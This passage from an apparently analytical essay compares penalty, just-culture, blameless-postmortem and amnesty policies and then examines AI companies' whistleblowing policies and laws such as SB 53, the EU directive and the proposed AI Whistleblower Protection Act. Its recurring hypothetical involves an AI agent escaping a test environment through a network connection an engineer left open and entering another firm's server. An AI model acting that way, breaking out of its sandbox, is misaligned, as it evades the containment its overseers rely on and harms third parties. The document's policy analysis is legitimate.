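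A company can often get the benefit of knowing who was involved without recording fault. Its safety team could keep the engineer's name for as long as it needs to ask her questions, and record what happened without blaming her. If the team later saw that she had left several connections open, it could give her training or a better checklist. Naviair makes a similar distinction when it retrains an air traffic controller. The team's record becomes a fault record if her manager or a promotion panel can read it, so the value of this approach depends on who has access and for how long.

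### Penalty, record and loss of anonymity

Of the three possible causes of silence, the penalty has the strongest evidence. In the audit experiments, people said they were less willing to report when they expected blame, and in the injury cases, real money affected what was logged. Edmondson's results and the increase in Danish reports after immunity also support this. None of these completely isolates the effect of formal punishment, but it would be surprising if something else explained them all.

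In *The Impact of Anonymity on Responses to Sensitive Questions* (2000), Ong and Weiss tested how the loss of anonymity affects candor. They gave students an opportunity to cheat, found out independently who had done so, and later asked them about it. Cheaters were much more likely to admit it on an anonymous questionnaire than on one that the researchers only promised to keep confidential. This is a cleaner test than any of the hospital studies because the researchers knew who had cheated and changed only the promise. But the students had little at stake, and nobody needed to ask them afterwards how they had cheated.

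The effect of recording fault has the weakest direct evidence, although fault records were the subject of the worst result in the 2016 hospital survey. The closest thing to a real test comes from the same national database of malpractice payments, the National Practitioner Data Bank, which opened in 1990. Insurers normally paid the claims both before and after it opened, but afterwards even a small payment created a permanent entry under the doctor's name, which hospitals would check before hiring. *Impact of the National Practitioner Data Bank on Resolution of Malpractice Claims* (Waters and colleagues, 2003) compared claims from before and after the opening and found that doctors and their insurers had become less likely to settle, especially for payments under $50,000.

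Doctors thus seem to have resisted a record even when somebody else was paying. This supports the idea that a record is a burden in itself, the quantity k in the earlier calculation. It doesn't show how large that burden is for someone deciding whether to report a mistake. A doctor facing a claim has already been accused, and refusing to settle is different from staying silent. Some of the doctors may also have been innocent and not wanted a payment to suggest otherwise.

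The order would probably change if it were based on the size of the effects rather than the quality of the evidence. A record that costs the engineer a promotion may matter more to her than a week's suspension, and anonymity matters little to someone everyone can identify. Her company would have fairly good evidence that waiving the penalty would help. The evidence about recording fault comes mainly from hospital staff's stated worries and the behaviour of doctors facing claims, neither of which measures how many mistakes people kept to themselves.

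## Which conduct should remain punishable?

A company that waives penalties to get more reports still has to decide which penalties to keep. It could base punishment on the harm people caused or on the choices they made, or it could excuse everything they report. These policies treat an engineer very differently on the same facts.

### Three policies, one open connection

*Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001), a guide for hospital executives by a consultant on human error, describes a points scale that Parkland Hospital in Dallas used to apply to nurses' drug errors. A nurse received between 4 and 17 points for the type of error, the drug and the way she gave it. The outcome added 5 points if the patient came to no harm, 15 or 25 for an injury, and 70 for a death. A nurse who scored above 55 could be dismissed. The worst error therefore scored 22 if the patient was unharmed,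 enough for a written warning, while the mildest scored 74 if the patient died. Marx pointed out that a drunk nurse who was lucky could keep her job under this scheme, while a well-meaning nurse could lose hers over one mistake.

On a scale like Parkland's, the engineer would receive a mild penalty if she remembered the connection at midnight, but would probably lose her job if the agent found it first, even though her conduct up to midnight is the same in both cases. Leniency about near misses should encourage people to report them. But the threatened penalty is harshest after an agent has escaped, when the company most needs to know where else connections are open.

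Punishing by outcome is easy to administer, because managers don't have to work out what anyone was thinking. Criminal law does this too, punishing a drunk driver more severely for killing someone than for damaging property. Marx accepted punishing by outcome for people who intend harm, but objected that others can control only the precautions they take, not when they will make an error. AHRQ PSNet's *Making Just Culture a Reality*, an account from a Minnesota hospital group, adds that judging by outcome looks inconsistent and irrational to staff.

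Excusing everything would remove the engineer's fear of a penalty, but it would also protect people like the laboratory technologist in another of Marx's examples. She was supposed to have a second person check a unit of blood before she issued it. The only person available was a supervisor she disliked, so she skipped the check and forged a colleague's initials. The blood happened to be correct. Marx knew of no organisation that would excuse recklessness towards other people's safety, even among those that called themselves "blame-free". A company that promises to excuse everything will therefore probably break its promise the first time it meets such a case, and staff will then trust it less to excuse ordinary mistakes.

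The psychologist James Reason described a middle course, just culture, in 1997. According to the American Nurses Association's *Just Culture*, he meant an atmosphere of trust in which an organisation rewards people for providing safety information but makes clear what conduct it will not accept. Marx sorted conduct into four overlapping categories: error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation. A simpler division into honest error, risky habit and recklessness later became common. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

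Knowingly breaking a rule is not always reckless. Marx describes a hospital worker who drew blood early in the morning from a patient who disliked the bright lights. She knew she had to label the tubes at the bedside, but she labelled them at the nurses' station so that she could turn the lights off quickly. There she mistook another tube for one of hers and labelled that too, and her patient later had a bad reaction to a transfusion. Marx did not consider her reckless, because she had seen no significant risk in labelling the tubes away from the bedside. He also asked whether she would have told the same story if she had expected discipline for knowingly breaking the rule.

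That question matters because people often break rules knowingly. One US airline found that knowing violations contributed to over half of its maintenance mishaps. If it had punished everyone who admitted to breaking a rule, it would probably have heard mostly from mechanics who claimed to have followed the rules.

Reason's substitution test helps to separate a shared habit from a personal failing. Managers ask whether a colleague with similar training and experience, knowing only what the person knew at the time, would have done the same. The engineer passes the test for opening the connection, because most of her team does so to install software, and almost anyone could have forgotten to close it. The company should console her for forgetting, coach the whole team about the shortcut and give them a safer way to install software.

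The test would excuse her even if the team's habit were extremely dangerous. It is fair not to single her out for a habit her team shared, but the company should ask why her manager tolerated it. The test's result also changes once the company has warned the team that an agent escaped through an open connection, because anyone who leaves one open after that knows the risk.

| What the engineer did | Punish by outcome | Excuse everything | Just culture |
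|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot the connection and closed it at midnight | Mild penalty | No penalty | No penalty; coaching on the shortcut |
| Forgot the connection, and the agent got out | Severe penalty | No penalty | No penalty; coaching on the shortcut |
| Left it open on purpose after a warning, without harm | Mild penalty | No penalty | Discipline |
| Signed for a network check she had not done, without harm | Mild penalty | No penalty | Discipline |

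Marx reprints two corporate policies that show how much the wording matters. Under a 1996 policy, employees who reported an error of judgement within ten minutes were still suspended without pay for five days, had a letter kept on file for 18 months and could not be promoted during that time. An international airline's policy protected staff who reported from blame, even for breaching standard procedures, unless they had been violent, caused deliberate damage or acted recklessly. It did not protect staff who failed to report.

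### Who draws the line

The table makes the decision look easier than it is. Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, argued that organisations spend too much effort on where to draw the line and too little on who gets to draw it. He saw culpability as a judgement people make after an event that others could reasonably describe differently. For example, managers may ask whether someone knowingly violated a procedure. But people constantly adapt written procedures to get their work done, and the word "violation" implies the rule was right and the worker was wrong.

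Dekker's main example is a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after his operations. He faced manslaughter charges. Dekker noted that one could also blame how hospitals introduce doctors from abroad, the lack of regular skills checks, or the hospital's use of medical students instead of regular junior staff to assist him. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Similarly, a security manager might see the engineer's action as a clear breach, while her teammates see it as the normal way to install software.

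This makes any promise with an exception for "gross negligence" less certain than it sounds. A 2003 European directive told states not to prosecute people over incidents they had reported, except in cases of gross negligence, but each state's own courts decided what counted. Dekker cites a 50% drop in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. He took the figure from another author, and something else may have contributed to the drop, but it suggests that one disputed judgement can discourage many people who had no part in the case from reporting.

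The usual reply is that, in practice, a hospital has to decide what to do about the technologist who forged the initials, even if her conduct can be described in many ways. In an interview with Dekker for AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety website, the physician Robert Wachter described just culture as a way to balance attention to systems with the need to draw lines somewhere. Dekker accepts that people can make such judgements, but he objects to guidance that treats the line as a fact to be discovered.

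To address his objection, a company could publish worked examples in advance, include engineers who do similar work on the panel, and allow an appeal to someone outside the team. The airline committees that review pilots' reports already share the decision this way. Peers understand the pressures of the job better than a personnel manager does, though they may excuse a dangerous shortcut because they take it themselves.

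Dekker's alternative is a restorative process. Managers use a checklist (Dekker, 2024) to ask who is hurt and what those people need, instead of which rule someone broke and what penalty fits. The process should involve everyone affected in deciding what to do, help them cope emotionally, return the person who broke the rule to work and deal with the underlying causes. The engineer might explain the shortcut to other teams, help seal their environments and go back to her job.

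Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024), in *Restorative Just Culture*, describe how this worked for a Dutch military pilot whose commander had begun to doubt his judgement. The commander heard the pilot's side and gave him no formal warning, but colleagues kept gossiping. The commander then cancelled flights so the squadron could meet. The pilot expressed remorse and promised to do all he could to keep everyone on board safe, and his colleagues were understanding.

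The evidence for this approach is thin. Boskeljon-Horst and her colleagues compared seven cases, four of them unpublished, and had taken part in most of them as observers or facilitators. In their work on evaluating restorative practices, de Boer and Kaptein call the evidence of economic benefits anecdotal. It is also unclear what the process offers when someone has forged a safety check and is not sorry. A company could use it for errors and risky habits while keeping ordinary discipline for recklessness.

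### Reviews without blame

Many software companies try to keep discipline out of the investigation by holding a blameless review, often called a postmortem, after a serious failure. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in a 2012 article, which he later reposted on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers who contributed to a failure describe in detail, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they had expected and assumed. Allspaw argued that an engineer who expects a reprimand will leave out the details that explain the failure, so it will happen again.

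He denied that this frees people from responsibility, because Etsy expects them to help prevent the next failure. He also thought managers needed the people doing the work to tell them where acceptable behaviour ends.

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's handbook on reliable services, calls for a written record of the incident, its impact, what staff did to limit it, its causes and the follow-up work. Teams agree in advance which events require a review, such as any loss of data. Writers must assume that everyone involved had good intentions and acted correctly on the information they had. The chapter comes from the handbook's first edition, and Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* page now offers a completely rewritten second edition, so current practice may differ.

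Google's companion workbook has a chapter of the same name, *Postmortem Culture*, which compares a bad and a good review of a real outage. A bug had caused Google's maintenance software to erase the disks of a whole class of machines around the world. The bad review holds one engineer solely responsible, describes carelessness in emotional language and proposes making people less prone to error. The good one blames nobody and explains which gaps in the software allowed the mistake. People are still accountable for the repairs, each of which has an owner, a priority and a way to tell when the work is finished.

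A blameless review of the engineer's case would record when she opened the connection, why, and what she expected to happen, without calling her careless. A useful fix would be a program that prevents a test from starting until the connection is closed.

A review that leaves out blame can still identify the engineer, and Google recommends sharing reviews as widely as possible, so her manager could read hers and mark her down for it. Google advises against stigmatising people or teams that produce many reviews, and recommends rewarding good reviews through performance management. In 2014 an engineer told a company-wide meeting how he had taken down a critical service for four minutes. Colleagues applauded loudly and gave him two small bonuses. But his was an easy case, because he had tested his change thoroughly and reversed it at once.

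When similar failures recur, the workbook tells managers to ask whether earlier repairs are late, whether new features are taking priority over reliability, and whether the last fix was superficial. Three years after the disks incident, Google had a similar one, but the earlier repairs greatly reduced the damage.

These questions don't cover someone who keeps making the same mistake after the company has fixed the system. Marx looked for two causes: a task that invites errors, or something wrong in the person's life, including distress over an earlier mistake. He recommended retraining, support or a different job, none of which he regarded as punishment. Managers can take these steps through ordinary supervision, without involving the review. If someone ignores a risk after coaching, managers can treat the next occasion as recklessness, since the person now clearly knows about the risk.

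Google says its reviews have led to fewer outages, but the handbook gives no figures comparing teams with and without them. Google can also reverse many software failures in minutes. An AI company whose agent has entered another firm's server will face more pressure to name the person responsible.

### When the breach comes with the report

The researcher who read the logs without clearance is harder to judge than the engineer. He knowingly broke a rule that many of his colleagues would probably have followed, but doing so was how he learned what he is now reporting. The breaches that OpenAI alleged when it dismissed three researchers in 2026 raise a similar question. Two American schemes forgive lesser breaches to obtain a more important report, although neither matches the researcher's case exactly.

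Members of the US military who had been sexually assaulted often feared that reporting it would expose their own misconduct, such as underage drinking. In the defence act for the 2021 fiscal year, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to address this, according to NCVLI's *Safe to Report Policy for Service Member Victims of Sexual Assault* (2024). The Department of Defense's *Safe-to-Report Policy* (2025) now protects victims from discipline for minor "collateral misconduct", whoever they tell about the assault. This misconduct can occur around the time of the assault or the report, or later. The policy generally treats underage drinking, breaking a curfew and a forbidden relationship with the suspect as minor.

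A special prosecutor's office first assesses the victim's misconduct. If it does not take up the matter, the victim's commander decides whether the misconduct was minor. Federal News Network's *New sexual assault policies across the military* explains that commanders consider factors such as the victim's age and experience, and whether the suspect had authority over the victim. They can still discipline a victim for serious misconduct. Mic's *This policy wants to make it easier to report sexual assault* adds that the protection does not cover breaches that endangered a mission or caused significant harm.

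Many victims can predict from the published examples how a commander will decide, but the others must report before they know the outcome. Commanders may also take steps that are not formally disciplinary, such as temporarily suspending someone's access to critical positions. The policy's effect on reporting would be hard to isolate because the Army introduced its version at the same time as the new prosecutors.

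Universities face a more urgent version of the problem when a student has alcohol poisoning and friends hesitate to call an ambulance because they have all been drinking illegally. Cornell University introduced a medical amnesty in autumn 2002. *Safety first* (Lewis and Marchell, 2006) found that alcohol-related calls to emergency services rose in each of the next two years. In surveys, students became less likely to cite fear of getting the drunk person into trouble as a reason not to call. The share of students who had a follow-up session at the health centre after an emergency rose from 22% to 52%.

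These results are encouraging but do not prove that amnesty caused the calls. The Gordie Center's *What is Medical Amnesty?* notes that Cornell ran a large publicity campaign at the same time. More students might also have become dangerously drunk. The rise in follow-up sessions shows that a university can waive the penalty and still require something of the student.

Cornell also had to widen its medical amnesty. At first it covered only the campus, and local police could choose whether to follow it elsewhere, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *C.U. Medical Amnesty Gives Students Break* (2003). The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Medical Amnesty Policy Expanded to Include Drug Emergencies* (2012) reports that the university extended it to drugs in 2012, partly because callers often can't tell what someone has taken. Similarly, an engineer who finds strange traffic at night can't be expected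 to classify it before she knows whether she can safely report it.

The researcher's unauthorised search differs from underage drinking because it produced the information. Forgiving a victim for drinking gives nobody a reason to drink, but forgiving all unauthorised searches could encourage staff to browse confidential files and look for a justification later. A company could excuse him if he had reasonable grounds for concern, opened only what he needed to check it, and took the result straight to the safety team. It could still punish him for copying customers' data or reading colleagues' messages. If the company suspends his access during the investigation, it should set a short time limit, since a long suspension would look like retaliation.

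### What forgiveness might cost

Medical amnesty for student drinkers provides a test of whether forgiveness makes people careless. Haas and colleagues studied a policy change affecting first-year students in California (1,200 of them, according to Banerjee, a health reporter). They found more requests for help on campus but no increase in drinking or related problems, according to HECAOD's summary, *A medical amnesty policy (MAP) increased help seeking on campus*. After Georgetown University adopted an amnesty, students called for help earlier and needed advanced life support less often, according to Public Health Post's *College Drinkers Call for Help*. The Georgetown findings do not show whether students drank more.

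Neither study had ideal conditions. The US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, in a rating sheet hosted by the University of Virginia, found the research on amnesty policies too sparse or too mixed to judge. Students also have a strong personal reason to avoid alcohol poisoning, whereas an engineer who takes a shortcut mostly puts others at risk. A company could test the effect directly by counting the open connections in a random sample of environments before and after it announces the promise.

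Critics also worry that forgiveness shields managers, since a review in which nobody is blamed also spares whoever set an impossible deadline. But punishing the person closest to the event can protect managers even more. Boskeljon-Horst and her colleagues describe a transport worker whose supervisor ordered him to send dangerous goods that nobody had packed or labelled properly. He objected six times. Inspectors happened to be at the destination and gave the worker 15 fines of up to €1,500 each, which the authorities later withdrew. In another case, Dutch flight crews had complained about exhaustion for five years and heard that their careers would suffer if they persisted. A company can forgive an engineer for taking a shortcut and still punish a manager who knew about it and suppressed complaints.

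A guilty person might also rush to report first to escape punishment, but this works only if the company rewards speed regardless of conduct. The international airline in Marx's guide gave credit for reporting when it considered discipline, but did not excuse recklessness. The American aviation waiver likewise excludes deliberate violations. Cal Poly's *AOD Amnesty Protocol* (2022), which covers alcohol and drugs at a Californian university, gives no protection if the same incident involved sexual assault or damage to university property, and allows a harsher penalty for failing to call for help. An early reporter can still influence how others understand the incident, which is another reason to save the logs first.

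People harmed by a mistake may feel that forgiveness denies them an answer. In one of the Dutch cases, a baby with several serious conditions died after repeated surgery. The parents found the hospital's explanations inadequate and threatened to sue. The hospital arranged for a retired surgeon from outside to answer their questions, and they came to accept that the death was a plausible outcome of the treatment. One of the researchers had helped set up the process, and other families might well have wanted punishment as well as answers. But the firm whose server the agent entered will want to know what the agent did and whether it could happen again, and the engineer is more likely to help answer that if she does not expect to lose her job.

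## What are AI company staff promised when they report?

OpenAI promises not to punish staff for raising a safety concern in good faith. It makes no such promise about any breach of their own that they reveal in the process, and most laws that protect AI staff don't cover such breaches either. OpenAI wrote its policy after a dispute over a separate question, whether staff could speak about the company's risks at all.

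### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by not signing, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and told senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees.

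That July, whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the SEC about the company's contracts. According to a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman, from the Office of Senator Warren (2024), they alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up payments that Congress meant as a reward for reporting. Warren's office also asked whether the employee handbook or the employment contract would prevail if the two conflicted, which matters to an employee who reads a generous policy after signing a strict contract.

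In June 2024, while the exit agreements were still in the news, the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Sherry lists four requests to AI companies:

- Make and enforce no agreements that stop people from criticising the company.
- Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators.
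- Support open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
- Do not retaliate against staff who go public when official channels have failed.

The fourth and last request covered confidential information as well as opinions. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* quotes it as applying to people who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed." The signatories were asking companies to excuse an incidental breach of confidentiality if the person had tried other routes first. They did not ask for leniency towards staff who had helped cause the danger. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members, which partly answered the second request but not the fourth.

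### What OpenAI promises

In October 2024, OpenAI published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2024). It banned retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern proved unfounded. It also forbade staff to try to identify anyone who had reported anonymously, and asked people not to investigate their concerns themselves. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced it with a 13-page policy whose main text omits the last two provisions (OpenAI, 2026).

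OpenAI's current policy separates misconduct, which includes breaches of law or company rules, from AI safety concerns. A safety concern can be any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. This partly answers the complaint in the 2024 letter that ordinary whistleblower law ignored dangers that were not yet illegal. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. People lose protection if they knowingly report something false or misleading.

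OpenAI staff can report concerns to a manager, to the legal or personnel teams, or to Compliance, the team that oversees the process. They can also use an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, and OpenAI says it can't access the metadata that would identify them. They may report to a regulator, to Congress or to the California attorney general without telling the company first. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days, except in unusual circumstances.

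OpenAI makes a substantial promise to the colleague who watched the engineer's team skip the network check. He can report the shortcut anonymously, as either a breach of security rules or a safety concern, and OpenAI threatens to discipline anyone who retaliates against him.

The engineer would get much less protection from OpenAI's policy. It defines retaliation as adverse action taken because someone used their rights under the policy or to discourage people from raising concerns, so disciplining her for leaving the connection open would not count. A lower appraisal might not count either, because "Retaliation does not include honest feedback or performance management." Investigators discuss their findings with colleagues such as HR, then report to the appropriate manager to decide the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI restricts the information to people who need to know it, but it doesn't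 promise to keep a finding out of the engineer's file or to refrain from using her account against her.

She might do better to raise the open connection as a safety concern. Compliance would then review it with experts and could take it to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says this review is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, so it is not a formal investigation. However, nothing in the policy stops Compliance from opening a misconduct case on the same facts.

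She might have a defence, because OpenAI's examples of misconduct include "intentional violations" of its policies on developing, testing and using AI safely. Forgetting to close a connection is unintentional, so it may fall outside that category, much as it would be excused under just culture. But she opened the connection on purpose, and OpenAI's examples of security misconduct, such as bypassing access controls, are not limited to intentional acts.

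The researcher who read the logs without clearance would, even unintentionally, be reporting himself. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes improper system access and mishandling restricted data, along with leaks to the media. These were presumably breaches before 2026 too, but they now appear in the same document that invites staff to come forward. One exception might help someone like him. Taking documents outside OpenAI's systems counts as theft "unless protected by law", so he would need a law that protected him.

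OpenAI (2026) adds in a note published with the policy that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. The company has therefore not accepted the fourth request in the Right to Warn letter.

OpenAI came closer to promising leniency in October 2026, when it defended its dismissal of three researchers over their handling of sensitive information. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said they would continue to be "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes." In the statement, they did not define a good-faith mistake or say who would decide what counted as one. An employee who relied on this assurance would have to admit a mistake before knowing whether it would be forgiven.

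### Other companies

Anthropic has published a reporting policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for assessing and limiting the dangers of its models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, stresses that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct and breaches of law under policies it had not made public when AIWI reviewed the document. If the engineer worked there, her protection might depend on whether the open connection broke the scaling policy or only an ordinary security rule.

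Anthropic (2023) logs changes to its scaling policy, and an entry for March 2026 describes a revision of the reporting policy. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation, which could help someone who isn't sure whether she has anything to report. The American prosecutors who interviewed accomplices in confidence offered something similar, but they also promised not to use what they heard. Anthropic's log entry doesn't mention such a promise or leniency for the person reporting.

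Most of what the public knows about the other companies comes from their own answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The institute asked about whistleblowing for its index of AI companies' safety practices, and its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) gives the replies. In the table, the OpenAI column describes the company's 2026 policy, and the other columns rely mainly on these replies. The companies may have described their policies too favorably, and Anthropic revised its policy after replying.

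| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | Misconduct, and safety concerns that involve no breach | Breaches of law or of its safety framework, other safety concerns, pressure to lower standards, misleading statements; the public policy covers only the scaling policy | The same subjects as Anthropic, according to its answers | Breaches of law |
| Anonymity | Anonymous hotline that allows two-way contact | Anonymous reports with technical protection, and confidentiality for named reporters | Anonymous reports with technical protection | Anonymous reports, with no technical protection specified |
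| Who investigates | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team; Compliance and experts review safety concerns | A function that can investigate senior managers without management's approval | As at Anthropic | As at Anthropic |
| Good-faith test | Reasonable belief | Good faith or reasonable cause | Good faith or reasonable cause | Good faith or reasonable cause |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes, with discipline for offenders | Yes, with discipline for offenders and a procedure for claims | Yes, with discipline for offenders and a procedure for claims | Protects good-faith reporters, but details no penalties, procedure or remedies |
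| Leniency for the reporter's own breach | None in the main text | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

None of the questionnaire's 16 questions covered what happens to someone who reports their own breach, so the last row doesn't prove that three companies have refused leniency. A company could have a private rule on this, but it won't encourage staff to report if they don't know about it.

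Some of the answers also overstate what the policies protect. One question was whether a company protects staff who go to outsiders, including regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "Full", the most protective answer, but explained in a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. Journalists are not in that category, and according to the policy's European appendix, the law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances.

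xAI keeps its policy private, and the reason it gave in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025) was "Only applies to xAI employees". The same is true of most staff policies, including those that other companies publish. Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and said it had several internal policies as well. AIWI doesn't regard this as publication. In AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it listed Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as companies that had yet to publish a whistleblowing policy. Meta is also missing from the questionnaire's published answers.

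### What the law adds

Staff may be unable to enforce even a clear promise. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim it. American technology companies typically employ people "at will", which means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. The engineer could end up like the Chicago distillers, who kept their side of a bargain that no court would enforce. She has a stronger legal claim if a statute covers her.

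The table compares the main laws, with a federal bill in the last row.

| Law | Whom it covers | Which concerns count | Does it excuse an incidental breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | Partly: a company can't use a contract or policy to block a protected report |
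| New York's general labour law, alongside the RAISE Act | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Not expressly |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Staff, former staff, applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and people who help them | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Yes, if the disclosure was necessary and the person committed no crime to get the information |
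| US trade-secret immunity, since 2016 | Any individual | A suspected breach of law, reported in confidence to an official or a lawyer | Yes for revealing the secret, but not for unlawful access to it |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal AI law, and failure to respond to a specific danger | No general excuse; it would ban retaliation for the report |

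California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is the only American law in force that was written for AI staff, but its whistleblower section is narrow. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that gets into one firm's server would usually fall far short. The colleague would have a better case if the skipped check broke the company's published safety framework, since the Act requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

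The researcher may not be covered, because his job on another team might not involve managing safety incidents. OpenAI lets all staff use its anonymous channel for these concerns. AIWI takes this as a sign that the company may treat everyone as covered, but a court could disagree.

SB 53 also gives employees who report their own conduct a possible argument against punishment. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If the engineer closed the connection at midnight and only her report revealed that it had been open, she could argue that the company would not have punished her without the report.

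American courts have not always accepted this argument under similar laws. In *Koziara v. BNSF* (2016), a railway worker reported an injury, and the company's inquiry found evidence that he had taken railway property, so it dismissed him for theft. A federal appeals court ruled for the company, even though the injury report had started the events that led to his dismissal. Theft is much worse than a forgotten connection, but the court's reasoning would make it hard for the engineer to rely on the Californian rule.

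New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets safety and incident-reporting duties for developers of the most capable models. It has no whistleblower section like California's, so staff in New York depend on the state's general labour law. That law may become more useful once the Act is in force, because employees will have more kinds of legal breach to report.

European staff have broader protection. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a report of badly managed testing can concern a breach of law even if nobody has been harmed. The directive's rules on secrecy and obtaining information, described earlier for the researcher, now also apply to these reports.

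The legal protections described in OpenAI's appendix for the European Union come close to meeting the fourth request in the Right to Warn letter. According to the appendix, the law may protect someone who goes to the press if they have already reported internally or to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. It may also protect someone who reasonably believes that the public is in imminent or manifest danger, or that going to the authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A researcher in Dublin could therefore have a legal defence for a public disclosure that a colleague in San Francisco would lack.

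American trade-secret law offers narrower protection. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can't be held liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or reports of dangers that break no law. The Act also doesn't authorise unlawful access to material, so the researcher could still be held liable for opening the logs even if he was allowed to report what they contained.

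Many other federal protections depend on whom a person tells. AIWI cites *Digital Realty*, a Supreme Court ruling that the anti-retaliation section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who follows her company's advice to raise a concern internally first can therefore have less legal protection than one who goes straight to the SEC.

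The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report dangers that are not yet illegal, even if they have no formal safety role. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. The bill would protect the colleague but would not resolve the engineer's difficulty.

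Congress might also weaken California's existing protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a proposal to override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the proposal, said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. It isn't clear from this account whether California's whistleblower section would survive. Trahan's co-author, Jay Obernolte, also co-sponsors the whistleblower bill, so he may want federal protection for staff in any final deal.

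### Independent assessments

AIWI has published the most thorough assessment of OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. It worked with outside specialists in whistleblower law to compare the 2024 version with the European directive and best-practice principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. It shared the results with OpenAI, which said it was already revising the policy. In a preliminary review, AIWI found that the 2026 version significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy of any frontier AI company.

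It praised three improvements: the stronger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the deadlines for replying to people who report. It still found no way to appeal the outcome and no clear evidence that Compliance is independent of executives. OpenAI states only in the European appendix that it needs a reporter's consent before sharing their identity, so staff elsewhere can't tell whether the same rule applies to them.

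AIWI also compared the policy with SB 53. OpenAI had the required anonymous channel and ban on retaliation, but its policy didn't commit it to several other duties under the Act, including monthly updates to the person who reported, quarterly reports to directors and officers, and a yearly notice to staff about their rights. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do all of this without mentioning it in the policy.

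None of the gaps that AIWI listed in January concerns leniency for the reporter's own breach. The omission is understandable, because AIWI used standards written for people who report the wrongdoing of others. But a company could meet all of AIWI's recommendations and still leave an engineer who has committed a breach with good reason to keep quiet.

AIWI advises staff to consult an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern. As evidence that internal reporting is risky, it cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone isn't enough to conclude that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally. If nine in ten whistleblowers go to their employer first, they would make up about nine in ten retaliation cases even if both routes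 carried the same risk.

Other observers doubt the companies' motives. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, published before OpenAI's revision, questioned how much of the 2024 policy was public relations, since the policy followed the row over exit agreements. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. It also reported that an unnamed company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign for companies to publish their policies. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, AIWI's co-founder Koch (2026) argued that the October dismissals exposed the dangers of self-regulation.

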